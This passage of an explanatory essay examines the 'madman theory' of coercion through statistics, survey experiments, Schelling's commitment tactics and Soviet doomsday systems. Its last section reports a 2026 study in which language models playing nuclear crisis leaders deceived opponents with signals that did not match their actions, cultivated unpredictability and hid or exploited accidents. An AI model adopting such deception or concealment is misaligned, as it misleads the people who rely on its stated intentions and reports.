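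Between 1986 and 2010, a strong reputation for madness was associated with a rise from 0.23% to 1.02% in the yearly chance that a pair of countries would sign such a pact. With a slight reputation, the chance was only 0.29%. The effect of a strong reputation was smaller when the countries were far apart and when the weaker country already had many allies, as one would expect if frightened neighbours were looking for protection.

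The leaders themselves also have to agree, and the study proposes that they sign to escape isolation or to suggest that their aggression is limited to a few issues. Under McManus's typology, that limited kind of madness would be the more useful one. No data on the leaders' intentions support this explanation, and the numbers would be the same if they signed for other reasons.

Nonaggression pacts only partly support the idea that leaders thought to be mad struggle to coerce others because their promises aren't trusted. The pacts suggest that other governments want reassurance from such leaders, but a government that thought a leader's promises worthless would have little reason to sign one. Leaders with strong reputations for madness were also more likely to sign defence pacts and agreements to consult each other in a crisis, so something other than fear may lead them to sign treaties in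 general. A nonaggression pact also binds both sides, so signing one doesn't mean the other country has conceded anything.

### Reputation and performance

McManus's scores measure how mad leaders were thought to be, but not whether they were trying to seem mad. Some high-scoring leaders may have been performing, some may have had poor judgement, and some may have had powerful enemies who spoke to journalists. If only a few were following a madman strategy, the group's average result shows little about how well a skilled performance would work.

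A further problem is that leaders with genuinely poor judgement may fail because they pick fights they can't win. McManus pointed out in her article for LSE that true madness is likely to cause strategic errors even if appearing mad has benefits. She later removed the disputes she considered strategic blunders, and in the remaining 707, leaders with strong reputations for madness still met more resistance. Bad judgement is therefore less likely to explain the whole effect, although this test depends on a researcher's ability to recognise a blunder.

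The scores also combine situational and dispositional madness, which McManus's typology separates. If situational madness helps leaders and dispositional madness hurts them, the average effect could be harmful even though some leaders gained from their reputations.

McManus's data leave out private performances like the one Nixon attempted in 1969. If a leader had frightened foreign governments between 1986 and 2010 while the press still thought him sane, he would have scored zero, and his success would have counted as evidence of how well sane leaders do.

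## Experiments on how people respond to seemingly irrational opponents

Newspapers had good reason to call Saddam Hussein crazy after he invaded Kuwait, so McManus could not fully separate the effects of Saddam's reputation from the effects of the invasion. Experimenters can separate such effects better by describing the same foreign leader to two randomly chosen groups of people and telling only one group that he is irrational. If that group is clearly more willing to give in, the description is almost certainly the reason, because nothing else about the leader differs.

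### Gains abroad and losses at home

In *Madman or Mad Genius?* (2023), the political scientist Joshua Schwartz reports five survey experiments on the madman theory. He concludes that perceived madness gives a leader limited advantages in coercing foreign adversaries but significant disadvantages at home. He thinks earlier research underestimated the international benefits. McManus had mostly found, using statistics, that strong reputations for madness do harm.

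The evidence on whether seeming mad hurts a leader at home comes from surveys of the American public. In his article on Trump's tariffs for Responsible Statecraft, Schwartz explains that voters value competence and are unlikely to approve of a leader who seems crazy. Alexander Hamilton similarly complained that defects of character made President John Adams, a member of his own party, unfit for office. Nixon said in 1973 that the American system would throw out a madman after about four years. Schwartz sees this as a main reason Nixon hid his own madman act from the public.

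Unpopularity at home can cancel out what a leader gains abroad by seeming mad. Suppose meeting a demand would cost a government $10 billion, and the threatened tariffs would cost it $2 billion a month. The government thinks there is a 40% chance that an ordinary president would impose the tariffs and keep them for a year. Refusing would cost it an average of 0.4 × 12 × $2 billion, or $9.6 billion, slightly less than conceding.

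If the president seems mad, the government might raise its estimate from 40% to 60%. Refusing would then cost it $14.4 billion on average, so it should concede. But if it also expects angry voters to make him drop the tariffs after eight months, the expected cost falls back to $9.6 billion (0.6 × $2 billion a month × 8 months), and the president gains nothing by seeming mad.

Tariffs are especially vulnerable to this problem because voters pay for them every month. Schwartz adds that people tend to dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size, so higher prices now may matter more to voters than a promise of more factories later. A president's staff can also obstruct him. In 2017, when Trump wanted to leave the trade agreement with South Korea, his economic adviser Gary Cohn reportedly took the withdrawal letter from Trump's desk before the president could sign it.

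Voters have less influence over a threat that a leader can carry out in an hour. They could punish a president for a nuclear strike only after it had happened, although fear of their reaction might still restrain him. A dictator also has less to fear from public disapproval, so Schwartz's findings about Americans may be little help in judging how much Kim Jong Un's reputation for irrationality hurts him at home.

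### Fanatics, fools and madmen

"Mad" can mean that a leader sees the world wrongly or that he is bad at getting what he wants. Campbell-Seremetis (2020), in the University of Chicago dissertation *Fanatics, Fools, and Madmen*, distinguishes biased leaders, who misread evidence, from incompetent ones, who plan and govern badly. Campbell-Seremetis calls a leader who is biased but competent a Fanatic, one who is objective but incompetent a Fool, and one who is both biased and incompetent a Madman. The dissertation compares a Fanatic to a driver who is looking at a different road but can handle the car and doesn't want to crash.

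His first experiment asked 1,119 Americans, recruited online, about a crisis with an imaginary country called Mykonara. Everyone read the same account of the crisis and of Mykonara's strength. Some then read one or two short opinion articles about its leader, Ekon Omari. The article on bias described him as a delusional, narcissistic ideologue who let his emotions dictate his beliefs and surrounded himself with yes-men. The article on incompetence said he had no military skill and had weakened himself with badly planned purges. Other versions said the opposite, and a control group read no article.

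The table shows the share of each group that did not favour diplomacy over force, first when asked which they preferred and then when asked which would work better. That share includes people who were indifferent as well as those who chose force.

| What people read about Omari | Did not prefer diplomacy | Did not expect diplomacy to work better |
|---|---|---|
| No article | 21% | 56% |
| Objective and competent | 32% | 46% |
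| Objective and incompetent (Fool) | 26% | 56% |
| Biased and competent (Fanatic) | 41% | 75% |
| Biased and incompetent (Madman) | 45% | 82% |

People who read that Omari was biased were far less likely than those who read that he was objective to think that reasonable arguments could persuade him. Dislike doesn't seem to explain this, because the articles moved people's feelings about him by at most 5 points on a 100-point scale. The psychologist Emily Pronin and two colleagues had similarly found in a 2006 experiment that people who read that terrorists were irrational became more supportive of military action and less supportive of diplomacy.

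When Campbell-Seremetis repeated the Mykonara experiment with a nationally representative sample of 977 Americans, the pattern was similar but slightly weaker. Of those who read that Omari was biased, 42.7% did not prefer diplomacy, compared with 33.5% of those who read neither description of him, a difference that was not statistically clear. The difference was larger when compared with those who read that he was objective, of whom 26.3% did not prefer diplomacy.

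These findings don't help a leader who wants concessions. But Campbell-Seremetis also asked whether the United States should make major concessions to keep negotiations from breaking down. In the online Mykonara sample, 66% of those who read that Omari was incompetent preferred a breakdown to major concessions, compared with 49% of those who read nothing. This fits the shopkeeper's rule, since D is smaller when the enemy is incompetent.

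A second experiment replaced Omari with Kim Jong Un. Campbell-Seremetis ran it with 1,524 Americans in June 2018, nine days before Kim and Trump met in Singapore, when most of the participants must already have heard a lot about Kim. Among people who read that Kim was biased and competent, 71% thought major concessions were better than a breakdown, compared with 57% of those who read that he was biased and incompetent and 58% of those who read that he was objective.

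Americans were most willing to concede to a leader who seemed unreasonable but good at his job, while one who seemed incompetent at everything gained no such advantage. Campbell-Seremetis calls this the best evidence for the madman theory in his dissertation, although he argues overall that leaders who seem irrational do worse. The finding supports a narrower strategy than Nixon's phrase suggests.

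The same description could make people more supportive of both force and concessions because, Campbell-Seremetis argues, a biased leader won't respond to argument, which leaves the target with threats and material offers. The target chooses between these based on how damaging a fight would be. Campbell-Seremetis finds the same mixture in Kennedy's handling of the Cuban missile crisis, when Washington thought Khrushchev was biased but capable. It blockaded Cuba and privately offered to remove its missiles from Turkey, but made little attempt to reason with him.

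A leader who convinces his opponent that talking is useless therefore takes a considerable risk. He may get a concession, but he also strengthens the case of anyone in the other government who wants to attack him.

### How people decide that a leader is irrational

Participants in those experiments were told that a leader was biased. In another experiment, Campbell-Seremetis examined how people reach such a judgement for themselves. In June 2019 he showed 2,000 Americans eight pairs of imaginary leaders. Each leader had threatened to attack a neighbour unless it handed over disputed land, and participants chose which of the two was more likely to have been irrational in making the threat. A computer randomly assigned each leader nine characteristics, including his ideology, religion, race and way of speaking, the wealth of his country, and its military power compared with the neighbour's.

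Economic and military power mattered most to whether people thought a leader irrational. This makes sense, because a weak country takes a bigger gamble when it threatens a strong one. Among the leader's own characteristics, ideology and personal behaviour seemed the most promising explanations. Campbell-Seremetis saw the exercise as a way to find ideas worth testing, not as a test of what causes people to think a leader irrational.

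If the result holds, leaders of weak countries will find it easiest to seem irrational when they make threats, but they usually have the least power to hurt anyone. Leaders of strong countries can do more damage, but their threats may look like ordinary bullying. North Korea is unusual because it is much weaker than the United States but can still devastate Seoul.

People may also rely on what experts say. In a smaller version of the experiment, with 500 participants, Campbell-Seremetis added a line about whether experts doubted the leader's state of mind, and it had an overwhelming influence on the answers. He had expected this, because people taking a quick survey can save effort by agreeing with the experts. Officials have better information and stronger reasons to think for themselves, so the finding may not apply to them. But it suggests that a government could make its own public more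 willing to fight by describing a foreign leader as irrational.

American policy towards Iran shows how much such judgements can differ within one country. After Hassan Rouhani won Iran's presidency in 2013, Obama's administration came to see Iran's leaders as more reasonable and negotiated limits on their nuclear programme. Many critics still thought those leaders were fanatics, and Trump later withdrew from the agreement. Campbell-Seremetis thinks these beliefs helped to shape the policy but doesn't claim they decided it. Psychologists have found that people readily see those who disagree with them politically as biased, so an American's view of an Iranian leader may partly reflect their own politics.

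### Negotiators whose moods change

The people in these surveys recommended a policy to their government. In negotiation experiments, participants bargain for themselves, against someone whose behaviour gives them reason to think he is unpredictable.

In 2013 Marwan Sinaceur and three colleagues published three experiments on what they called emotional inconsistency. In the first, pairs negotiated face to face, and one member of each pair either expressed anger or alternated between anger and happiness. In the second, participants received angry messages, happy messages or a mixture from a simulated opponent. In the third, they read about a negotiator who was either angry or emotionally inconsistent. Sinaceur told INSEAD Knowledge that, with all three methods, people were more likely to win concessions by alternating anger with another emotion than by being angry throughout.

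The researchers attribute this to people feeling less in control of the outcome when their opponent is inconsistent. Ellsberg's blackmail victim weighs costs and risks before giving in, but someone who feels they are losing control of a negotiation may concede without doing so. If so, unpredictability could work even when it gives the target no good reason to yield.

The cheerful moments may also reassure people. An opponent who is always angry may seem impossible to satisfy, while one who sometimes smiles gives them some hope that a better offer will please him. In the shopkeeper's terms, the changes of mood might lower q as well as raise p. A leader with a general reputation for madness doesn't usually offer this encouragement.

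Rice Business, a magazine from the university where one of the researchers taught, mentions two limits. Longer negotiations may call for a more measured approach, and an opponent's moods probably won't worry someone who already has an attractive offer from somebody else. The second limit is important for compellence because a government that can sell its goods elsewhere, as Canada partly can, has less reason to put up with an erratic customer.

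A madman strategy also requires acting. Program on Negotiation's *Emotion in Negotiations* advises people not to cultivate an air of inconsistency, because it is unclear whether faking it helps or hurts. In the first experiment, someone deliberately produced the changes of mood, so a performance can evidently work for one meeting. But the experiment does not show what happens when the other side has a strong reason to look for pretence, as Soviet diplomats did with Nixon.

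*Expressing anger in conflict* (Van Kleef and Côté, 2007) is part of a body of research which has found that powerful people who show anger are more likely to get their way, while powerless people who do so are more likely to suffer for it. A strong leader may therefore gain by losing his temper, but it is hard to credit the anger alone, because his opponent also knows how much harm he can do.

### Why the experiments look better for the theory

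The experiments support the madman theory more than McManus's statistics do, though less than it may seem. McManus counted how often governments responded to threats with force, while Campbell-Seremetis also asked about concessions. His results on whether to use force, the question closest to hers, supported the theory no more than her own did, since people favoured force more when they thought a leader was biased. They disagree mainly about whether perceived madness can sometimes win concessions as well.

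Part of the difference is due to random assignment. The experiments have the better method on this point because the leader's past and his country's strength are the same in every version of the story.

But experiments of this kind also leave out the most difficult part of a madman strategy, which is convincing the opponent. Nixon had to persuade Dobrynin that he was losing control, and Dobrynin could weigh this against everything else he knew about Nixon, whereas the survey told participants that Omari was delusional. The experiment with Kim partly tests how much this matters, because participants already had opinions of him. The gap in support for force between those who read that the leader was biased and those who read that he was objective fell from about 14 percentage points with Omari to 6 with Kim. The gap in judgments of whether force would work better fell from 32 points to 11.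 Participants were still willing to concede to a competent but biased leader, so that result isn't just a product of using an imaginary country.

Although the country was real, participants did not have to bear the consequences of recommending concessions to Kim or favouring force. Even the most realistic survey cannot make people fear for their own city. The political scientist Joshua Kertzer and his co-authors have used eight survey experiments, on several subjects in political science, to examine how imaginary situations, named countries and added detail affect results.

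Most of the participants were also ordinary citizens, while officials usually decide whether to yield to a foreign leader. Researchers have given the same two experiments, neither of which concerned leaders who seemed mad, to American citizens and State Department employees. The employees were more opposed to attacking other democracies and had stronger preferences about war and peace in general. These results suggest that citizens are an imperfect guide to how strongly officials would react, though officials might still react in the same direction.

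The number of decisions may matter more than any of these differences. In a typical survey, the experiment ends once a participant recommends a concession, so the participant never learns whether the concession brought peace or led Omari to demand more territory. A government in a real dispute has to live with the consequences, and McManus expects a reputation for madness to do its damage at that stage. She has since tested the theory with survey experiments.

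Campbell-Seremetis's experiments ask about a single crisis, so they can't show whether people who concede to a seemingly mad leader become less willing to concede to him again. A direct test would have the same leader make a second demand, sometimes after keeping his word and sometimes after breaking it. If people did become less willing to concede, the experiments and the statistics could both be right.

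## Claiming that the decision is out of one's hands

Leaders who seem mad find it hard to convince anyone that they will stop once they get their way. This is easier for a negotiator who says "my board won't let me pay more". He can be calm, friendly and obviously sane, and by describing his limit he shows the other side exactly what will satisfy him. In the shopkeeper's terms, he can raise p without raising q. But the other side has to believe that the limit exists and that nobody can lift it in time.

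### Agents with no authority to yield

Schelling (1956) explained the tactic in *An Essay on Bargaining*, an economics article published four years before *The Strategy of Conflict*. He imagined a house worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants to pay only $16,000. An agent can get it for $16,000 if his board of directors has authorised no more than that and can't meet again for several months, and if the seller knows all this. Arguing with the agent is then useless, and the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

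A buyer without a board could make a legally binding bet with someone else that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would cost him more than $21,000 in all, which is more than the house is worth to him. A forfeit of $3,000 would be too small, because he would still gain by paying anything up to $17,000, and a seller who knew this would hold out for more.

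Negotiators can also give away authority they already have. Suppose union leaders want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. They may persuade their members that the company can afford $2 and that only incompetent negotiators would settle for much less. Management then faces a strike that the leaders helped to cause but can't prevent.

Having no authority also protects people from threats. Schelling mentions trucks with signs saying that the driver could not control the alarm and locks. A robber who believes the sign has no reason to point a gun at the driver. Police officers got similar protection from numbered tickets that they could not erase. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the motorist could not then withdraw the ticket.

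The tactic fails if both sides use it. If the seller binds himself to accept no less than $19,000 while the buyer binds himself to pay no more than $16,000, there is no sale, although many prices would have suited them both. Schelling thought this especially likely when people bargain by letter, because each may sign a commitment before the other's arrives.

### Leaders constrained at home

A president who needs a legislature's approval resembles the agent with a board. Putnam (1988) described international negotiation as a game played at two tables, with foreign governments at one and voters, legislators and interest groups at the other. He used the term "win-set" for all the agreements that the people at home would accept, with or without a formal vote. A small win-set gives a negotiator leverage but makes the talks more likely to fail.

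Suppose countries X and Y are dividing something worth 100, and X's legislature will approve any deal that gives X at least 30. The table shows how a stricter voting rule in Y might affect the outcome.

| Vote that Y needs at home | Least that Y can accept | What Y might get |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 40 | 40 to 70 |
| Two-thirds | 60 | 60 to 70 |
| Unanimity | 75 | No deal |

American negotiators used this kind of leverage in talks over the Panama Canal. The secretary of state repeatedly warned the Panamanians that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty, and President Jimmy Carter wrote to Panama's leader, Omar Torrijos, that further American concessions would endanger it. Torrijos could verify that the American constitution required two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, but he could only guess how the senators would vote.

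Putnam quotes a British diplomat who called complaining about domestic constraints "the natural thing to say at the beginning of a tough negotiation". If everyone complains, the other side learns very little from the complaint alone. Putnam adds that the complaint is harder to believe from a dictator's diplomats, since the dictator seems able to approve whatever he likes.

A leader with little authority also has trouble making promises. Congress once refused to abolish a customs rule, the American Selling Price, after American negotiators had agreed to drop it. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiators did not choose to break the agreement. A leader therefore has to convince the other side that his legislature will approve the deal on the table but would reject one slightly better for that side. Carter did this in 1978 when he persuaded the West German chancellor, Helmut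 Schmidt, that he could not end controls on American oil prices immediately but could do so by 1981. He sent a senator to Bonn to help make the case.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Voters can also bind a leader by punishing him for breaking his word. Fearon's *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997) compares this way of tying hands with sinking costs, which means paying in advance for something such as mobilising troops.

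Suppose a leader would lose 10 by giving up an island and 20 by fighting for it. He would rather give it up, and his opponent knows this. If he publicly promises to fight, and voters would punish him with a further loss of 15 for backing down, he would now lose 25 by giving up the island, so he will fight. If he instead spends 15 on moving troops, he would lose 25 in total by giving up and 35 by fighting, so he still prefers to give up. The spending can only suggest that he cares a lot about the island, since a leader who cared little would probably have saved the money.

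In Fearon's model, leaders who send either kind of signal never bluff. They do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. Fearon calls it a puzzle that the model's reason for ruling out bluffing doesn't seem to hold in every real case. The political scientist Slantchev argues that military moves fit both categories, because they cost money in advance and make it harder to back down later.

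### Asking for someone who can decide

When a sales assistant refuses a discount, the shopper may ask for the manager. Schelling described a similar way for the seller to get around the buyer's $5,000 bet. The person who took the bet collects nothing if the house sells for $16,000, so the seller can offer him, say, $500 to cancel it and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. He should accept, which would free the buyer to pay more. To prevent this, the buyer could bet with so many people that the seller couldn't bargain with them all, or with someone who is very hard to reach.

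When a negotiator says his hands are tied, governments can try to deal with someone who has more authority. Putnam thinks diplomats behave rationally when they refuse to negotiate with someone of lower rank, because a country might otherwise get the best terms by sending a clerk. They may also insist that a negotiator get permission to compromise before the talks begin, or lobby the people who are supposedly holding him back. In 1977, Italian unions and left-wing parties strongly opposed the spending cuts that the International Monetary Fund wanted. The Fund's negotiator consulted them directly and put more emphasis on long-term investment, without dropping the Fund's short-term demands. The Italian Communists supported the new version at first, but their support later collapsed.

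Giving an opponent a way to concede without losing face can also work. Schelling suggested showing him that he has misread his own commitment, or that a moderate concession would be consistent with it. This suits an opponent whose commitment is real but vague, such as a promise to accept only a "proportionate" share of the costs.

The target may also doubt that the limit exists. Suppose a seller would rather keep his house than sell it for less than $15,000, and he thinks a buyer's agent with no limit would eventually pay $19,000. Compared with that price, accepting $16,000 would cost him $3,000 and losing the sale would cost him $4,000. His critical risk is therefore 3,000/4,000, or 75%, so he should refuse unless he is at least 75% sure that the agent can't go higher. The shopkeeper's critical risk was 1%, so he needed to be only 1% sure before giving in. A claim of limited authority is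 therefore a weak tactic in ordinary haggling unless the agent can prove it, but it becomes stronger as the target stands to lose more from a breakdown.

Targets have some reason to start out sceptical of such claims about war. Reiter (2025), in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, argues that governments nearly always avoid tying their hands because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. He finds that every alliance since 1945 has flexible wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. If he is right, μ, the share of speakers who are really bound, is very low among leaders who say they will have no choice but to fight. Reiter thinks governments avoid some forms of hand-tying precisely because they could make backing down impossible, so he does not conclude that tying hands would fail. He allows for exceptions and limits his argument to war, so it is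 little guide to the behaviour of house buyers or trade negotiators.

### Doomsday machines

Giving the decision to a machine seems to solve the negotiator's problem, because the target cannot ask to speak to a manager. The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme case in 1960. Air Force Magazine's *Herman Kahn’s Doomsday Machine* (2014) describes a computer that would set off bombs able to destroy the Earth if anyone attacked the United States, and that nobody could stop. Kahn imagined the machine to expose the absurdity of the common view that any nuclear war would be automatic and total, not to propose building one.

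Stanley Kubrick consulted Schelling while working on *Dr. Strangelove*. In the film, the president's adviser explains that the Soviet machine is convincing because it "rules out human meddling".

The Soviet Union later built a system, officially named Perimeter and also called Dead Hand, that journalists have often compared to the one in the film. Soviet leaders feared that American Pershing missiles in West Germany could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes and kill them before they could order a response. According to an account on Daily Kos (2009), a leader who received a warning could switch on Perimeter and pass the decision to someone else, so he did not have to decide in those few minutes.

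Perimeter was mostly dormant until a high official switched it on in a crisis, according to Isegoria's *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009). It then checked seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of nuclear explosions. If it found them, it tested its links to the General Staff, the headquarters of the armed forces. According to Engadget's *Hitting the Books*, it did nothing further if the links were working, but if it got no response, it gave a junior officer in a bunker the power to launch.

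A person still had to take the last step. Accounts differ on whether one officer or three or four would have been in the bunker, but Reiter concludes that neither Perimeter nor any other system has given a computer the power to start a war. RAND calls Perimeter automated because it could allow a launch without real-time orders from national leaders, and treats a false alarm in the system as one way a nuclear war could start by mistake. Both descriptions can be true, since leaders could lose control of the decision without handing it to a computer.

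An officer who had just seen evidence that his country had been destroyed might well have launched. But when the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009) asked Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet rocket forces, what he would have done in the bunker, Yarynich replied, "I cannot say if I would push the button."

### Why a secret machine cannot deter

Like the machine in the film, Perimeter could not have frightened the Americans unless they knew about it. Smith's *the dead hand* (2009) reports that Thompson found that neither George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, nor James Woolsey, who ran the CIA in the 1990s, had heard of it. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* notes that experts had published articles about the system since the early 1990s, but by then the Cold War had ended.

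Yarynich and another Soviet source, Zheleznyakov, said that Perimeter was meant to restrain their own side, according to WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again*. A leader who sees what looks like an incoming attack may launch at once for fear of losing the chance to retaliate. If he knows that others can retaliate after his death, he can wait to find out whether the alarm is real. This purpose fits the secrecy better than deterrence does, because it works even if the enemy has never heard of the system. It is also nearly the reverse of a madman strategy, because it gives leaders a reason to stay calm. However, the explanation comes from people on the Soviet side, who may have wanted to present the system favorably.

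The United States had a less automated equivalent and told the Soviets about it. From 1961 to 1990, it kept aircraft known as Looking Glass in the air at all times, so that someone could order a missile launch if an attack destroyed the command centres on the ground. Thompson considers this stabilising because the Soviets knew that a surprise attack would not prevent retaliation. The crews could have refused to give the order, but Looking Glass was still the better deterrent of the two because the Soviets knew it existed.

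### Leaving a nuclear threat to a computer

No government has openly used an automated launch system to back a demand, so there are no historical cases to study. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) used three survey experiments in Britain to test how people would respond to such a threat.

The story is set in 2030, with Vladimir Putin still in power. Russia has invaded Estonia, which Britain and the other members of NATO have promised to defend. In the first version, Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces, but doesn't explicitly threaten to use nuclear weapons. Participants answered questions about this and then read a second version, in which Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries if NATO ignores this warning.

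In the first study, in September 2023, half of the 800 members of the public read that Putin would make the final decision. The other half read that a computer would make it instead, and that an artificial intelligence system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft.

Making the threat explicit had a large effect, whoever was in charge of the weapons. The share of people who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35% to 56%, and support for crossing it fell from 54% to 45%. Automation raised the perceived risk further. On average, people put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher when a computer would decide than when Putin would. They were also more reluctant to cross the line, with 20% strongly opposed, compared with 10.9% when the decision was Putin's.

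Schwartz and Horowitz ran a harder test in February 2024 with about 1,060 members of the public. They removed the sentences about who would make the final decision, because someone might be able to override a real system. Automation still made the threat more credible. People were again somewhat less willing to cross the line, but this difference was not statistically significant.

The third study, in October 2024, used the same weaker wording with 117 members of Parliament. Each MP read both nuclear threats, in random order. The table compares the automated threat with the one that Putin controlled.

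| | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower | No clear difference | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of a nuclear accident | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No clear difference |

The MPs put the chance of nuclear use at 39.1% with a computer in charge and 38.5% with Putin in charge, yet they were less willing to defy the computer. The difference in support was statistically significant but fairly small, at 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale.

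### Why MPs might yield to a threat they find no more credible

Schwartz and Horowitz suggest two reasons. MPs may have felt less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, partly because nobody can reason or bargain with it, and some may have preferred a limited loss to an uncertain chance of catastrophe. MPs may also have thought that voters would more readily forgive them for backing down if they could point to something as unprecedented as an automated launch system. The experiment didn't test either explanation. Voters' forgiveness would matter most to elected politicians, which might help explain why the effect on support was clear among MPs but not in the second public study.

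Fear of accidents is a less convincing explanation. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that it might encourage a target to back down, as in brinkmanship. But they asked about a nuclear weapon going off by mistake even if NATO stayed behind the red line. In the shopkeeper's rule, that danger is part of q, the chance of punishment after conceding. In the first study, automation raised p by 12.3 points and the perceived risk of an accident by over 13. Among MPs, the gap between the two risks was about 12 points with Putin in charge and 11 with the computer. If people had weighed these risks as the rule recommends, automation would not have made them readier to yield.

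They may have reasoned differently. Some might have expected Russia to switch the system off once NATO gave way, which would make the risk of an accident short-lived. Others may have been frightened by the idea of a computer with nuclear weapons and not compared the two risks.

In the public studies, explicit nuclear threats also hurt Russia's interests by making people see it as more dangerous, want more military spending, and become less willing to give up Britain's nuclear weapons. Automation did not clearly worsen these reactions in the first study, perhaps because they were already so strong.

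### Proof that the machine is on

All three studies gave the automated threat a great advantage over an ordinary claim. Schwartz and Horowitz told participants that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed Putin's order and that the launch system was on, so participants did not have to decide whether to believe Putin when he said that the matter was out of his hands.

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that doubt about whether the system was on could weaken the threat, and they leave this for later research. Suppose a target thinks there is only a 20% chance that the computer is in charge, and otherwise treats the threat as one that Putin controls. By a rough calculation, the 12.3 points that automation added in the first study would shrink to about 2.5. They could disappear entirely if the target took an apparent lie about the computer as a sign that Putin was bluffing about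 the rest.

Intelligence agencies would also find such a system difficult to verify. They might learn that an order had gone out but miss a hidden override that would let Putin back down. Russia could let foreign experts inspect the system, but they might then learn how to disable it. Thompson mentions this worry as one reason the Soviets kept quiet about Perimeter, according to The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009).

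## How language models fare when they act unpredictably or announce commitments

In the British experiments, people decided whether to defy a computer that controlled the weapons. Researchers have since put large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on both sides of a crisis or negotiation. These later experiments show how models respond to an opponent that acts erratically, makes threats or announces what it will do.

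### Three models in a nuclear crisis

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes the experiment closest to the madman theory. Kenneth Payne, who teaches strategy at King's College London, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two imaginary nuclear powers. Each model played each rival six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

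Each turn, each model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal stating what it would do and a private action, which could be different. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides moved at the same time and saw each other's signal and action only afterwards.

Gemini came closest to following a madman strategy. It wrote that "my reputation for unpredictability is a tool, not just a trait", and that it was calculating behind its bravado. It treated unpredictability as a strategy in 29% of its turns, compared with 14% for Claude and none for GPT-5.2. It was also the only model that deliberately chose all-out nuclear war.

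| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action roughly matched the signal | 71.7% | 75.3% | 50.0% |
| Action went further than the signal | 17.8% | 9.9% | 24.2% |
| Action stopped short of the signal | 10.5% | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Opponents' ratings of "highly credible" | 51% | 52% | 21% |
| Opponents' ratings of "not credible" | 8% | 9% | 21% |
| Wins against other models | 8 of 12 | 6 of 12 | 4 of 12 |

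When Gemini didn't do what it had signalled, it was about as likely to do something milder as something worse. An opponent who distrusted its signals therefore couldn't tell whether to expect less or more than it had signalled. The victim of Ellsberg's unpredictable blackmailer faces much the same problem.

Claude also deceived its opponents, but more selectively. At low levels of escalation, its actions matched its signals 84% of the time. Once it moved to nuclear threats and strikes, it usually went further than it had announced. Because Claude was reliable until the stakes rose, its behavior is a little like situational madness, which McManus expects to work better than the general kind. But Claude also predicted its opponents' moves much more accurately than Gemini did, which may explain its wins just as well.

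GPT-5.2 showed that a predictable player can still surprise an opponent. In games without a deadline, its opponents learned that it would hold back, and it lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it won six out of eight. In one of these games, it built up a record of restraint and then chose a large nuclear strike on turn 19, just after Gemini had predicted a conventional offensive.

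Gemini's poor win record is weak evidence that unpredictability loses games. It won four of its twelve games, and a player with an even chance in each game would win four or fewer about 19% of the time. Five of its eight losses were to Claude, and it broke even with GPT-5.2. Under deadlines, Gemini won a slightly larger share of its games (three of eight) than Claude did (two of six). The damage to Gemini's credibility is better established because opponents rated its credibility every turn, though those ratings come from only a few games.

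### Threats that never won a concession

Payne counted 285 threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". The opponent took a less aggressive action on the next turn after 77 of them, or 27%, and kept going or escalated after the other 208. By one of Payne's counts, opponents de-escalated after 4 of the 28 turns in which a model used nuclear weapons, or 14%.

King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) reports that nuclear threats "rarely produced compliance". In a strict sense they never did, because eight of the 30 options were concessions, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them in any game. The mildest action any model took was returning its forces to their starting positions, which happened 45 times. When a model de-escalated, it usually still attacked or threatened its opponent, but less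 severely.

These figures are weak evidence about a madman's threats in particular. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the 285 threats, Claude made 34 and Gemini made about 10. GPT-5.2 often failed to act on its threats, so its opponents had good reason to ignore them. Payne also doesn't give the rate of de-escalation for turns without a threat, so it isn't clear whether the threats helped, hurt or made no difference.

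The game's rules are another possible explanation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory, and a side that got five points ahead won. A model that backed down therefore risked losing ground immediately. Destroyed cities didn't count in the score, although fighting wore down both sides' forces. The two sides had little shared disaster to fear, because one side's loss was mostly the other's gain. In the shopkeeper's terms, c was high and D was low, so even a believable threat might not have been enough to make a model back down.

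### Accidents that nobody admitted

The game also included accidents, so a model could sometimes truthfully claim that an action had been out of its control. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, even just a threat, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with a more extreme one. The game revealed the accident only to the model whose action had been replaced. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games, and in two of those games they turned a severe action by GPT-5.2 into all-out nuclear war.

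The instructions prompted models to consider revealing these accidents, but none of them told its opponent that an escalation had been unintended. Some tried to exploit the accidents instead. After one accident, Gemini wrote that it would use the resulting "madman" perception to secure its gains, and GPT-5.2 noticed a similar opportunity after one of its own. Opponents generally treated the accidents as deliberate.

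The models had some reason to keep quiet about accidents. Admitting to one would have made a model look less aggressive, and its opponent couldn't have checked the story. But by keeping quiet, the models also gave up the main attraction of claiming to be beyond control, which is that a speaker can make a threat frightening without seeming to want a fight.

### How much of the madness came from the script

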